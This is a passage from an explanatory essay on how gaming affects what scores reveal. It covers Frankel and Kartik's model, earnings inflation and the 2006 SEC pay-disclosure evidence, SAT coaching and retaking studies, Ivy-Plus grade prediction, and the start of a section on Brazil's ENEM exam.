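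Frankel and Kartik plot a case with three equilibria, where the correlation is −0.99. The weights on the score are about 1.6, 2.9 and 3.8, and the corresponding R² values are 0.99, 0.92 and 0.38, although the same people take the same test for the same reward in all three. The score gets the largest weight where it is least informative, so a strong reaction to a score does not prove that the score is reliable. In this model, several equilibria with a positive weight occur only if the correlation is below about −0.975, whereas the swings in the platform's ranking needed a correlation of only −0.5.

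### When the observer wants the skill itself

Now suppose that the two traits are uncorrelated and that a college cares about both. It defines quality as

¾η + ¼γ

because it expects aptitude to matter three times as much as the ability to prepare. Here are three applicants:

| Applicant | Natural score | Gaming ability | Quality | Score at t = 0 | Score at t = ⅓ | Score at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
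| Eve | 60 | 20 | 50 | 60 | 66.7 | 80 |
| Finn | 66 | 12 | 52.5 | 66 | 70 | 78 |
| Gwen | 62 | 8 | 48.5 | 62 | 64.7 | 70 |

The right order is Finn, Eve, Gwen. Without gaming, Gwen beats Eve, because the test doesn't measure Eve's skill at preparing. At t = ⅓ all three are in the right order, and quality is exactly three quarters of the score. At t = 1 Eve overtakes Finn, because gaming ability has as much weight in the score as aptitude.

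The next table gives R² for this college and for two other observers, with a variance of 1 for each trait as before.

| Intensity of gaming (t) | Wants η only | Wants ¾η + ¼γ | Wants ½η + ½γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ⅓ | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

For the college in the middle column, some gaming is better than none as long as t stays below 0.75. Above that, the score is less informative than an ungamed one, even though the college values the skill that distorts it. An observer who values the two traits equally can tolerate much more gaming.

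Frankel and Kartik, who allow for an observer of this kind, ask how much it has to care about gaming ability before it would want more gaming than it gets in equilibrium. Let w be the share of gaming ability in quality, so that quality is (1 − w)η + wγ, and let the traits be uncorrelated. The dividing line is

w̄ = 1 − (√(1 + 4s) − 1) / (2s)

With stakes of 1, the line is at a w of about 0.38. Frankel and Kartik point out that the line does not depend on how much either trait varies, because at this value of w the equilibrium score mixes the two traits in exactly the proportions the observer wants. With stakes of 1, the observer gives the score a weight of 0.62 and applicants add 0.62γ to their scores. The estimate is therefore 0.62η + 0.38γ, plus a constant. This is quality itself, so nobody's quality is misjudged, however widely people differ.

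In equilibrium, an observer whose w is below the line gets more gaming than it would like, and one whose w is above the line gets less. The line is at about 0.58 when the stakes are 3.2 and about 0.78 when they are 16. So when a lot depends on a test, a college would welcome the gaming it gets only if it cared more about the ability to prepare than about aptitude.

Frankel and Kartik treat an observer who values the effort rather than the trait as a separate case. A school may make an exam count for more to get its pupils to revise, because revision does them good. That is a sound reason for an exam, but it doesn't make the results a better guide to the pupils' aptitude.

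### Skill that money buys

People who think gaming muddles scores can agree that diligence is valuable and still doubt that differences in gaming ability reflect differences in diligence. In their college example, Frankel and Kartik describe gaming ability as either a student's skill in studying to the test or the support available to her. A college has reason to want the skill, but the support may mainly reflect who her parents are.

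Suppose the college wants ¾η + ¼d, where d is diligence. The points that applicants add may come from diligence, from money unrelated to diligence, or from an equal mixture of the two. If each trait has a variance of 1 and none are correlated, R² is as follows.

| Intensity of gaming (t) | All diligence | Half diligence, half money | All money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ⅓ | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
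| 1 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

In the mixed case a little gaming still helps, but the gain is smaller and ends sooner, at t = 0.5 instead of 0.75. If money explains all the differences, any gaming does harm. The college's taste for diligence is the same in all three columns.

Knowing the scorer's quirks raises the same doubt. Reyes and colleagues mention case interviews, in which candidates talk through a business problem, as another signal that people prepare for. A candidate may do well because she reasons clearly under pressure, or because a friend at the firm told her which phrases the interviewers like. Knowing those phrases won't help her do the job. Likewise, a site owner's knowledge of how a search engine ranks pages doesn't help the people who use it to search.

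This reply has limits too. A consultant who can work out what an interviewer wants may be able to do the same with a client, so the same trick may be worthless evidence in one job and good evidence in another. Quirks can also become widely known, and once every candidate uses the phrases equally, the interviewers can allow for them, as Stein's investors allow for inflated earnings.

### What would settle the question

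Showing that scores predict later results, which testers call predictive validity, doesn't establish that gaming makes them more informative. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, in work on colleges that make admissions tests optional, cite a 2020 finding by the University of California's Academic Senate that scores predict students' success across demographic groups and disciplines, even after allowing for school grades. This shows that a good deal of information survives any gaming, but not whether scores would be more or less informative without it.

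For that, a researcher needs scores from similar people at low and high stakes, and a later outcome that the observer cares about, such as graduation. Ideally the same people would take the test twice. The low-stakes result then stands in for the natural score, and the rise in the high-stakes result is the gain from gaming. The researcher can estimate how well each predicts the outcome when both are in the same equation:

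outcome = a × natural score + b × gain

If b is zero, a gain adds no information beyond the natural score. Gains considered alone may still predict graduation, but only because able people gain more, and a college with accurate low-stakes scores would have no use for them. If b is positive, gaming ability has value of its own. How large b must be for the high-stakes score to be the better predictor depends on how much the gains vary. If gains are unrelated to natural scores and vary much less, a gained point must be worth more than half as much as a natural one. If they are unrelated but vary as much as natural scores do, a gained point needs to be worth only about 0.41 of a natural one.

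In practice, several things would blur the estimate. Some of the gain comes from students trying harder, as the American students in Gneezy's experiment did for money, and some comes from practice on the earlier test. If the low-stakes test is noisy, b can be positive just because gains are correlated with ability and so capture some of what the test missed. The score may also affect the outcome, since a student whose gain gets her into a better college may be more likely to graduate because of the college. To separate this effect from differences in student quality, the researcher would have to compare students on the same course.

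Comparing outcomes before and after a single rise in stakes also doesn't show whether a further rise would help. The college that wants ¾η + ¼γ would see R² improve from 0.90 to 1.00 as t rose from zero to ⅓, and it might conclude that preparation is good evidence. If it then made the exam even more important and t reached 1, R² would fall to 0.80 with the same applicants and the same definition of quality. A researcher would need outcomes from at least three levels of stakes to find out where the improvement stops.

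## Do managers' hidden incentives make earnings reports less informative?

In Stein's model, investors know why each manager inflates her earnings, but in Fischer and Verrecchia's they don't. Real investors are somewhere in between, so the choice between the models depends largely on how much managers' motives differ in ways outsiders cannot see.

These differences may be small. Bertomeu and colleagues point out that American companies publish a great deal about their managers' pay and share dealing, that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made misreporting legally riskier, and that specialist advisers now study pay plans for investors. But some investors still pay for help in judging managers' incentives. Ferri, Zheng and Zou (2017), in *Uncertainty in Managers' Reporting Objectives and Investors' Response to Earnings Reports*, quote from reports that a forensic accounting firm sells to its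 clients. In one, the firm warns that a company has added a cash-flow goal to its executives' bonus plan, and that managers sometimes respond to such a change by manipulating the new measure.

### When investors could first read the bonus plans

In August 2006 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, issued new rules on executive pay. Companies had to explain which measures and targets their executives' bonuses depended on, and how much the executives would earn by meeting them. They also had to list each executive's share awards and when she would fully own them. Investors reading an earnings report could now learn much more about what the manager stood to gain from good figures.

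The rules applied to financial years ending on or after 15 December 2006. Companies whose year ended in December had to comply almost at once, while those whose year ended between September and November had most of another year. Ferri and colleagues (2018) used this gap to compare the two groups' *earnings response coefficients*. This coefficient is how much a share price moves per unit of surprise in reported earnings. With a coefficient of 5, a surprise worth 1% of the share price moves the price by 5% in the three days around the announcement. The coefficient corresponds to β, the weight on the score.

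The sample contains 14,509 quarterly reports from 2,765 companies.

| Companies | Coefficient in financial year 2006 | Coefficient in financial year 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the new rules in 2007 (December year-end) | 4.57 | 4.67 | +0.10 |
| Not yet under them (September to November year-end) | 5.74 | 4.92 | −0.82 |

The December companies' coefficient rose by 0.92 relative to that of the comparison companies, about 20% of its starting level. Nearly all of this relative rise comes from a fall in the comparison companies' coefficient, so the estimate assumes that the December companies' coefficient would also have fallen without the rules. Ferri and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that the two groups followed similar paths before the rules and that a pretend rule change one year earlier had no effect. They also reweighted the comparison companies to match the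 December companies in size, growth, industry and several other respects. Without the reweighting, the relative rise is 0.65, and a rise that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the rules did nothing. For the reweighted estimate of 0.92, the figure is about 1%. Only 12% of the reports come from comparison companies, so an unrelated event that affected them in 2007 could have distorted the result.

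The details mostly fit the idea that investors had learned about managers' motives. The relative rise came from profitable companies, and there was no change at companies making losses. Ferri and colleagues suggest that loss-making companies tend to set bonuses by judgement or by non-financial goals, so investors learned less from their new disclosures. The rise was also larger at companies that the SEC did not criticise for poor disclosure, though the evidence is weaker. Investors usually react less, per unit of surprise, to very large surprises. This discount shrank at companies under the new rules, as expected if it had partly reflected investors' suspicion of gaming.

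This is the most direct test of the muddling model because the rules changed what investors knew about managers, and the researchers then measured how investors reacted. The calculation does not assume the model is true, so the coefficient could have stayed the same or fallen.

If the 20% increase is right and due entirely to better knowledge of motives, hidden motives had kept the coefficient at least a sixth below the level it would reach if investors knew them all. A sixth is the minimum because the rules may have left some motives hidden. Ferri and colleagues do not know the maximum, because the coefficient is also low for other reasons, such as earnings that do not last.

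### What else the rules may have changed

In Fischer and Verrecchia's model, investors also give a report more weight when they know less about the company, when the accounts contain less honest error, or when the manager has more to lose by misreporting. Ferri and colleagues see no reason why pay disclosures would reduce honest error. A pay plan may reveal a company's strategy, but that would make investors less uncertain about the company's value, so they would give its report less weight. If the disclosure rules had encouraged riskier pay and riskier business, earnings surprises should have become larger, but they did not.

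A higher cost of misreporting is harder to rule out as an explanation. A manager whose bonus targets are public may expect more questions when her company's earnings only just reach them. But this explanation also requires hidden motives, because the cost of misreporting does not affect the weight investors put on earnings when they know what every manager wants. A rise in that weight caused by a higher cost of misreporting would still be evidence of muddling, although investors might have learned little about any particular manager.

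The model also predicts that managers will inflate earnings more when investors give earnings more weight, but Ferri and colleagues did not find this. They measured inflation by *discretionary accruals*, the part of earnings that has not yet turned into cash and that the company's business does not explain. They found no difference between the two groups on any of four versions of this measure. They suspect that a higher cost of misreporting offset the stronger temptation to inflate earnings. They also accept that accruals may be a poor measure of inflation, or that the coefficient may have changed too little to affect managers.

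A higher coefficient does not prove that investors learned more from earnings. When managers' motives are correlated with company value, the weight investors put on a report can rise without its R² rising.

### Estimates that assume the model is right

Other researchers assume that a muddling model holds and estimate the hidden quantities that would make it reproduce real earnings and share prices, a method called *structural estimation*. This shows how large the muddling would be if the model were right, but it cannot test the model, because it treats any variation it finds as the kind of noise the model describes.

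Anne Beyer, Ilan Guttman and Iván Marinovic estimate that the noise added in reporting has, on average, 45% of the variance of the shocks to companies' underlying earnings. A single report, with no other information, would therefore explain about 69% of the variance in that year's shock. The researchers find that the noise matters much less for valuation, because the shocks persist. An improvement that lasts for years changes a company's value by more than it changes one year's earnings, so the noise is smaller relative to changes in value than to changes in earnings.

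Bertomeu and colleagues note that this method assumes a linear relation between price and earnings and can recover only the ratio of noise to real shocks. The noise here comes from uncertainty about which earnings figure the accounting rules would allow, whereas in Fischer and Verrecchia it comes from uncertainty about what the manager wants.

Bertomeu and colleagues add information about corrected accounts. Their sample has 27,806 annual reports from 2003 onwards, and companies later restated the earnings in about 11% of them. They assume that true earnings follow a bell curve in one version of their model and estimate the distribution from the data in the other. They measure the information lost as the typical error that remains in investors' estimates of true earnings, which can easily be converted into R². They also recalculate the loss after cutting the spread of managers' hidden motives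 to 1% of its estimated value.

| Version | R² for true earnings | R² if hidden motives hardly varied |
|---|---|---|
| True earnings follow a bell curve | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| Distribution of true earnings taken from the data | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The second row supports Bertomeu and colleagues' conclusion that hidden motives matter little, since removing nearly all the hidden variation raises R² by only about 0.03. In the first row, the same change raises R² by 0.35, so the information lost to hidden motives is large. In a third, simpler version with a straight-line price response, there is almost no hidden variation.

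The data don't clearly favour either row of the table. The second version matches the distribution of reported earnings better than the first but does worse on corrections, which it predicts will vary less than half as much as they really do. The 0.87 is also lower than expected. Managers in that calculation have almost no wish to move the share price in either direction, so their reports should be nearly exact and R² should be close to 1. The remaining loss probably comes from the way the method computes it. When Bertomeu and colleagues assume that all managers have the same motives, the model fits the data worse. This is some evidence for hidden differences in motives, but the comparison covers only models of this type.

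In *What does the market know*, Luneva (2022) fits a related model to data on 7,410 American companies from 1992 to 2020, using analysts' forecasts instead of corrected accounts. She assumes that these forecasts include the earnings inflation that analysts expect. She estimates that before a report comes out, investors already know about 77% of its information about the company's performance, but only 37% of its information about the manager's incentives. For the median company, she puts the standard deviation of the incentives that investors cannot see at about $25 million, compared with $14 million and $3.75 million in the two versions of Bertomeu and colleagues' model.

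Luneva also estimates that the 2006 rules increased what investors knew about incentives by 13%. This agrees with Ferri and colleagues' result but isn't independent support for it, since the earnings response coefficient is one of the figures her model is fitted to match. Her results suggest that knowing more about incentives makes prices only slightly more accurate. By her measure, a 1% increase in what investors know about incentives makes prices 0.07% more accurate, compared with 1.25% for a 1% increase in what they know about performance. Hidden incentives could therefore be widespread and still be a minor reason why share prices are wrong.

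### Honest mistakes

Companies also misstate their earnings by accident. In a letter to the SEC, Fang (2021) writes that she, Allen Huang and Wenyu Wang found unintentional misstatements in 2.75% of American companies' quarterly reports between 1996 and 2005, and intentional ones in 1.21%. They counted a misstatement as intentional if the company's announcement used words such as "fraud", or if an enforcement action or an investigation followed.

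Share prices reacted less to earnings surprises in industries where honest mistakes were more common. A low earnings response coefficient is poor evidence of hidden motives, because accounting error can also lower it. Bertomeu and colleagues include every correction that changed income, whether or not anyone meant to mislead, and their model has no separate term for honest mistakes. Some of the variation they attribute to motives may therefore be ordinary error.

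*Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias* presents a model in which honest mistakes make deliberate misreporting both less rewarding and less risky. In the paper's data, intentional misstatements became more common as an industry's rate of honest mistakes rose to about 8%, and less common above that. The average rate was 2.9%, so most companies were in the range where more honest mistakes went with more deliberate misreporting.

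These results come from ordinary regressions, so they do not depend on the model being true, as the structural estimates do. They do depend on companies in the same industry making mistakes at similar rates, and they cover only misstatements that came to light. Fang reports that deliberate misstatements are harder to detect where mistakes are common, so some of the decline above 8% may be a decline in detection. The regressions also do not measure how much managers' motives vary.

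### Companies that more people are watching

In *The economics of misreporting and the role of public scrutiny*, Samuels, Taylor and Verrecchia (2021) study whether public attention keeps managers honest. Attention makes managers who misreport more likely to be caught, but it also leads investors to put more weight on earnings, so managers gain more by inflating them.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Financial Misreporting* (2018) describes an earlier version of the study, which covers more than 300 restatements between 2004 and 2012 that resulted from fraud or an SEC investigation. The researchers measured attention to a company by the number of large institutions that owned its shares, analysts who followed it and media articles about it. Misreporting became more common as attention increased, up to about 17 articles a year and just over six analysts, and less common beyond that.

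The rising part of this pattern may partly reflect detection, since a company that nobody watches can inflate its earnings unnoticed. Detection cannot explain the falling part, because the most closely watched companies should be the most likely to get caught.

The study supports the idea, common to all the models of gaming in company accounts, that managers inflate earnings more when investors give earnings more weight. It doesn't show that investors lose any information as a result. Investors can count articles and analysts too, and if inflation depended only on such things, they could work out how much to subtract from each company's earnings, as investors do in Stein's model.

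### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Another pay disclosure rule would allow a sharper test than the average change in the coefficient. Once investors can read the bonus plans, they should subtract more from reported earnings when the manager has stronger reasons to inflate them.

In the earlier example, three companies each reported £1.5 million, and their managers had a z of 1, 3 and 5. Investors who knew those numbers would have subtracted £1 million, £3 million and £5 million. The earnings response coefficient could rise without investors treating the three reports differently, if they trusted all reports more or if all managers had stronger reasons not to misreport. Ferri and colleagues took a step towards testing whether investors make these separate adjustments by comparing groups of companies by how much their disclosures had improved, but they did not sort companies by what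 the bonus plans revealed about the manager's reasons to inflate earnings.

Researchers would also have to check whether reports had become more accurate, for example by testing whether earnings predicted companies' later cash flows better after the disclosure. If the coefficient rose but the predictions did not improve, investors might simply have become more trusting.

The amount of hidden variation is harder to measure, because restatements mostly come from companies that got caught. A regulator could audit a random sample of companies in depth and record how much each had inflated its earnings. Researchers could then compare companies that looked alike to investors, with similar bonus plans and similar analyst and press coverage. If these companies had inflated their earnings by similar amounts, Stein's model would be close enough for company accounts, however large the amounts were.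 If the amounts varied about as much as the companies' true earnings, Fischer and Verrecchia would be right that inflation destroys much of the information in the reports.

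## Do coaching and family income spoil admissions tests?

American colleges often use the SAT or the ACT, two standardised tests, to choose among applicants, and critics say richer families buy their children higher scores. Reyes and colleagues quote John Pérez, who chaired the University of California regents. He said that an SAT score is a better guide to how well students used preparation material than to how they will do in their studies, and that access to the material depends disproportionately on family income. In the muddling model's terms, he thinks the score mainly reflects gaming ability.

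Whether he is right depends on how many points coaching adds, who gets it, and whether students with equal scores do equally well at college. Richer students get more help with the tests. But coaching seems to add far fewer points than the firms that sell it have claimed, and at selective colleges poorer students do no better than richer ones with the same score.

### How many points coaching adds

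Briggs notes in *Causal Inference and the Heckman Model* that Kaplan and The Princeton Review charged roughly $800 for 30 to 40 hours of teaching, which they claimed raised scores by an average of 100 to 140 points on the maths and verbal sections combined. Most published research estimates the gain at 20 to 30 points. Each section is scored from 200 to 800, with a standard deviation of about 100.

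Comparing a student's scores before and after a course doesn't isolate the effect of coaching, because scores also change between sittings for other reasons, such as another term at school or practice from the first sitting. *Coaching for the SAT* (Powers, 1993) lists this comparison among the common misconceptions. Comparing coached students with uncoached ones deals with that problem, but students choose whether to take a course, and those who do may differ in ways that affect their scores (Briggs, 2001, *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation*). A large randomised experiment would solve both problems, but it would be expensive and hard to run.

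Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, used a national survey of students who were in the tenth grade in 2002 to compare 357 who took a commercial coaching course with 1,195 who did not. All of them had taken the PSAT, a preliminary version of the SAT. The coached students later scored 54 points higher on the SAT, but they had already scored the equivalent of 39 points higher on the PSAT. They were also more likely to attend private schools (56% against 43%) and to do more than ten hours of homework a week (40% against 25%). After the researchers adjusted for these and many other differences, 17 of the 54 points remained, 11 in maths and 6 in verbal. When they instead matched each coached student with a similar uncoached one and adjusted for the remaining differences, they got 15 points in maths and 9 in verbal.

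Other researchers have found similar figures with different students. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, surveyed more than 4,000 test takers, about 500 of whom had taken courses outside school. Ben Hansen reanalysed their data in 2004.

| Study | When the students took the test | Maths gain (points) | Verbal gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs (2001) | By 1992 | 15 | 6 |
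| Powers and Rock | 1995–96 | 13–18 | 6 |
| Hansen's reanalysis | 1995–96 | 23 | 0 |
| Domingue and Briggs | 2003–04 | 11–15 | 6–9 |

The College Board, which runs the SAT, sponsored Powers and Rock's survey and has an interest in a low estimate of coaching's effect. Domingue and Briggs, who worked at a university and had no College Board funding, got much the same result.

All four estimates could be wrong in the same way, because researchers can adjust only for differences they can measure. Domingue and Briggs calculated how far a moderately important unmeasured difference between the two groups could throw off their matched estimates, and found that the true effect could then be anywhere from 5 to 45 points in maths and from 0 to 25 in verbal. Even the tops of the two ranges add up to only 70 points, well short of 100. The figures also average over every kind of course, from cheap community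 classes to small groups taught by professors, and the College Board has changed the test several times since 2004.

Critics of the tests point to larger gains from intensive teaching. *Redux*, an article by FairTest, a group that campaigns against standardised testing, describes a course run by Jack Kaplan, a mathematics professor at Quinnipiac College. The course combined 20 hours of classes with 7 to 12 hours of individual tutoring, and his 34 students gained an average of 78 points in maths alone. FairTest's *Study* reports gains of 60 and 73 points in his earlier research, for two groups totalling 21 students.

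These are small groups of volunteers, and their teacher was measuring his own success. But *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps* (Goodman, Gurantz and Smith, 2020) finds that students who retake the SAT gain only about 15 points per section on average, so retaking alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 78. Some courses may therefore add much more than the averages in the table, at least for some students.

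### From points to lost information

In the muddling model, the loss of information depends on how much the added points differ between applicants. Suppose that the natural scores of a college's applicants have a standard deviation of 100 points on the two sections combined. Suppose also that 23% of applicants take a course, as in Domingue and Briggs's sample, that everyone who takes it gains the same number of points, and that the college cannot tell who took it. If coaching is unrelated to natural scores, R² for the natural score is as follows.

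| Points each coached applicant gains | Where the figure comes from | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Domingue and Briggs's regression | 0.995 |
| 70 | Top of their range with a moderate hidden difference | 0.92 |
| 140 | The firms' highest claim | 0.74 |

If the firms were right, coaching would muddle the scores considerably. Under the researchers' main estimate, it would muddle them very little, even if a few students gained a lot. For example, if one coached student in five gained 85 points and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would still be 17 points and R² would be 0.97.

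The effect could be larger at a college whose applicants have similar scores. If the standard deviation were 50 instead of 100, a uniform gain of 70 points would reduce R² to 0.74, but a gain of 17 would reduce it only to 0.98.

### Who gets the extra points

In Domingue and Briggs's data, coached students came from better-off families on average. Coaching also seemed to help richer students more, adding 15 points in maths and 9 in verbal for those in the top quarter for family status, compared with 5 and 2 for everyone else. Richer families may have bought better courses, but the survey did not record prices. Students who had taken advanced courses at school also gained more, about 22 points in total compared with 10 for those who had not. If academically stronger students are also better at gaming the test, coaching muddles scores less than the table suggests.

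Goodman and colleagues studied retaking the test, a cheaper way to raise a score. They had records of nearly 14 million students who finished high school between 2006 and 2014, when the SAT had three sections and a maximum score of 2400. Only 54% took it more than once. Students from families with incomes below $50,000 were 21 percentage points less likely to retake it than students from high-income families.

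Students who retake the test may be more ambitious than those who don't. To separate the effect of retaking from such differences, Goodman and colleagues compared students who scored just below and just above round numbers. A student who scores 1490 is slightly more likely to retake the test than one who scores 1500, although the two are almost equally able.

The second total was 46 points higher than the first on average, but the *superscore*, which combines a student's best result on each section, rose by about 90. Suppose a student scores 500 on all three sections, then 530, 480 and 540. Her total rises by 50, but her superscore rises by 70 because it keeps her earlier 500 on the second section. Nearly three quarters of four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they consider only a student's best result, and most of these use the superscore.

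If each retake adds 90 points, a 21-percentage-point difference in retake rates adds about 19 points to the average gap between richer and poorer students, on the 2400-point scale. This figure is rough because students who retake the test because they narrowly missed a round number may be unusual.

Goodman and colleagues also found that retaking helps low-income students more than high-income students. Some low-income students may have scored below their natural level the first time because the test was unfamiliar. Uneven retaking would then muddle scores partly by leaving some of them too low, and colleges would get better information if all students took the test twice. Cost explains only part of the difference in retaking, because low-income students could apply for fee waivers that made the first two sittings free. The date of the first sitting predicted retaking better than anything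 else in the data. Over 40% of Black, Hispanic and Native American test takers wait until their final year, when they have little time to try again, compared with just over 20% of white and Asian test takers.

The evidence on private tutors and extra time is thinner. Reyes and colleagues cite press reports that affluent students are more likely to get both. One headline from 2014 describes a tutor who charged $1,500 for 90 minutes and required 14 sessions, a total of $21,000. Such reports show that some families will pay a great deal for tutoring, but not how much it raises scores. Extra time is not always gaming. If a disability slows a student's reading, extra time may bring her score closer to what she knows.

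### What unequal help should do to college results

Richer students have higher average scores than poorer ones, but this gap does not show that the scores are muddled. If richer students went to better schools and learned more, they would score higher even if nobody prepared for the test, and each score would still exactly measure what the student knew. *Should Selective College Admissions be Test-Optional?* describes SAT scores as a composite of talent, family resources, school quality and many other things. A college may have good reasons to care how an applicant acquired her skills, but that is a different question from whether the score measures them.

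A better check compares students who have the same score but different backgrounds. Suppose coaching raises richer students' scores by 100 points but does not help them at college. A richer student with 1400 then has the skills of a poorer student with 1300, so she should get lower college grades than a poorer student with 1400.

The three views of gaming imply different college results for students with the same score. If all students inflate their scores equally, richer and poorer students should do equally well. If family money adds points but no useful skill, poorer students should do better. If preparation builds or reveals skills that colleges reward, richer students who prepared more should do as well as poorer ones, or better if those skills matter more at college than on the test.

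### Scores, school grades and equal results

Three recent studies cover the "Ivy-Plus" group of highly selective private American colleges, made up of the eight Ivy League colleges, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. Two of the studies measure success by first-year grade point average (GPA), which has a maximum of 4.0. *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* (Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2024) analyses students at Dartmouth and was written at the request of the college's president. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,620 students at several colleges in the group. The table shows how much of the variation in first-year grades each piece of information accounts for.

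| Information used | Dartmouth | Several Ivy-Plus colleges |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores alone | 22% | 19% |
| High-school grades alone | 9% | 5% |
| Both | 25% | 19% |

(The second column includes differences between colleges and between years.)

Test scores predict grades at these colleges better than high-school records do, but they leave most of the variation in grades unexplained. Friedman and colleagues found that, among students of similar background, those with the maximum SAT score of 1600 had a college GPA 0.43 higher than those with 1200. Students with a high-school GPA of 4.0 had a college GPA less than 0.1 higher than those with 3.2.

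Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) found in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?* that Ivy-Plus applicants with higher test scores were more likely to reach the top 1% of earners, attend an elite graduate school or work for a prestigious firm, after adjusting for the quality of the college they attended. Scores also predicted these outcomes among students with similar family incomes. That comparison matters partly because the outcomes may themselves depend on family connections. High-school grades had almost no relationship with the outcomes unless the researchers compared students from the same school.

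Friedman and colleagues also tested whether students with the same score earned the same grades. They compared students from four less advantaged groups with everyone else, allowing for other differences in background. The middle column shows the difference in first-year GPA at an SAT score of 1400. The last column converts that difference into SAT points, using the rate at which the other students' grades rise with their scores.

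| Group | GPA compared with other students who scored 1400 | Equivalent in SAT points |
|---|---|---|
| Less advantaged high school | −0.03 | −24 |
| Lowest family incomes | −0.04 | −36 |
| First in the family to go to college | −0.07 | −60 |
| Underrepresented ethnic minorities | −0.11 | −99 |

All four differences are negative. They would be positive if coaching had inflated richer students' scores and nothing else differed. Statistical error could explain the first difference, but not the others. The results at Dartmouth are similar. In Cascio and colleagues' equations, less advantaged students with a score of 1400 are about 0.05 below other students with that score.

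These results are strong evidence against very large score inflation. If richer students had 100 extra points that were no use at college, poorer students with the same scores should have had GPAs about 0.11 higher. Their GPAs were 0.04 lower, so something else would have to be lowering them by about 0.15, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Inflation of only 17 points would produce a difference of about 0.02, which is too small for this comparison to detect.

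Having to work during term or arriving with less practice at writing essays could hold down poorer students' grades. If so, coaching could have inflated richer students' scores by 20 or 30 points without showing up in the results. A college's predictions of grades would still be about right, but it could misjudge what poorer students could achieve with more support.

Test-day luck also pushes the comparison in this direction. Suppose natural scores average 1100 among richer students and 1000 among poorer ones, and luck accounts for a tenth of the variation in each group's scores. A student who scores 1400 probably had some good luck, and on average more of it if she is poorer, because her score is further above her group's average. The best estimate of her natural score is 1370 if she is richer and 1360 if she is poorer. So a fair but slightly noisy test should overpredict poorer students'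 grades a little, and about 11 points of coaching for richer students would cancel this out.

These comparisons also don't measure differences within an income group. If half of all rich students and half of all poor students took the same course, the two groups would do equally well at equal scores, but the scores would still be muddled. Only a change in how much coaching students get, or in why they get it, would show how informative the scores would be without coaching. The Brazilian exam that Reyes and colleagues studied provides such a change.

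### The applicants who are missing

Researchers can usually see college grades only for students who were admitted and enrolled. This biases comparisons, because a college that admits an applicant with a low score usually has another reason to want her. If that reason is a strength that also helps her get good grades, the low scorers at the college will do better than the low scorers it rejected would have done, and scores will seem to predict college grades less well than they do. Friedman and colleagues, who cite the economist Jesse Rothstein for this point, argue that this bias should not affect their comparison of test scores with school grades, provided that the hidden strengths are related to both in the same way.

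Their comparison of richer and poorer students depends on a similar condition, and there is reason to doubt that it holds. When Dartmouth required scores, less advantaged applicants with a 1400 were twice as likely to be admitted as more advantaged applicants with the same score. So the more advantaged students admitted with a 1400 may have needed stronger applications in other respects.

Suppose that applicants who score 1400 have other strengths worth 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points of college GPA, and that these three values are equally common among both richer and poorer applicants. The college admits richer applicants only if they have 0.2, but admits poorer ones with either 0.1 or 0.2. Its richer students' other strengths are then worth 0.2 and its poorer students' 0.15 on average, so the poorer students' GPAs will be 0.05 lower, even if the test is equally accurate for both groups. If coaching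 had also inflated the richer students' scores by 50 points, the two groups would do about equally well, and the college would see no sign of coaching.

This is probably the best argument against taking equal results at face value, but it depends on what the other strengths are. Chetty and colleagues found that three things give applicants from the richest 1% of families an advantage at Ivy-Plus colleges: having a parent who attended, recruitment as an athlete, and high ratings for non-academic achievements. None of the three was associated with better results after college, once the researchers had adjusted for the quality of the college. If these advantages got richer students in with a score of 1400, they would not make up for inflated scores. Friedman and colleagues also adjusted for family ties to the college and athletic recruitment. Chetty and colleagues' comparisons include applicants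 on the waiting list, many of whom went elsewhere, so this problem affects them less than it would a study of one college's students.

### Where school grades do better

Critics have stronger evidence outside the most selective colleges. Elaine Allensworth and Kallie Clark's 2020 study of Chicago public school students found that high-school grades predicted college graduation better and more consistently than ACT scores did. Allensworth told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that the study covered a general population of high-school students, before colleges had selected any of them. Studies of the University of California are mixed. One from 2007 found that school grades were better predictors than test scores, while the university's own 2020 analysis found that grades and test scores each improved predictions of first-year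 grades.

Friedman and colleagues suggest several reasons why scores do better at selective colleges. Many of their applicants have school averages close to 4.0, so grades cannot separate the best students. School grades also partly reflect attendance, which may matter more for finishing a degree than for getting an A in the first year. Neither explanation has much to do with coaching, and a test that nobody has gamed can still predict graduation badly if it measures the wrong thing.

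The economist Zachary Bleemer studied a Californian programme that admitted students with good school grades but low test scores. According to KQED's *Dartmouth will again require SAT, ACT scores. Other colleges won't necessarily follow*, he concluded that these students made good use of the university and went on to successful careers they would not otherwise have had. This is a good argument for admitting them, and it shows that students with low scores can still gain a lot from university. It does not show that coaching had inflated other applicants' scores, because a student can gain more from university than her classmates and still get lower grades than they do, as her score predicted.

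## What happened when Brazil turned a low-stakes test into an admissions exam

In 2009 Brazil's Ministry of Education redesigned an exam that measured high schools so that universities could also use it to choose students. Universities adopted it at different times, so for several years students in some states took it with a place at a leading local university at stake, while students elsewhere had much less to gain. Reyes and colleagues used these differences to measure how higher stakes change the information in a score. The latest version of their paper, from June 2024, has not been peer reviewed, and Reyes's August 2026 CV still listed it as a working paper.

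### One exam, different stakes

Since 2009 the exam, the ENEM (Exame Nacional do Ensino Médio), has had 180 multiple-choice questions in four subjects and an essay. Brazil's 59 federal universities charge no tuition and choose students by exam scores alone. Private high schools taught 14% of high-school students in 2009, but 47% of those entering federal universities.

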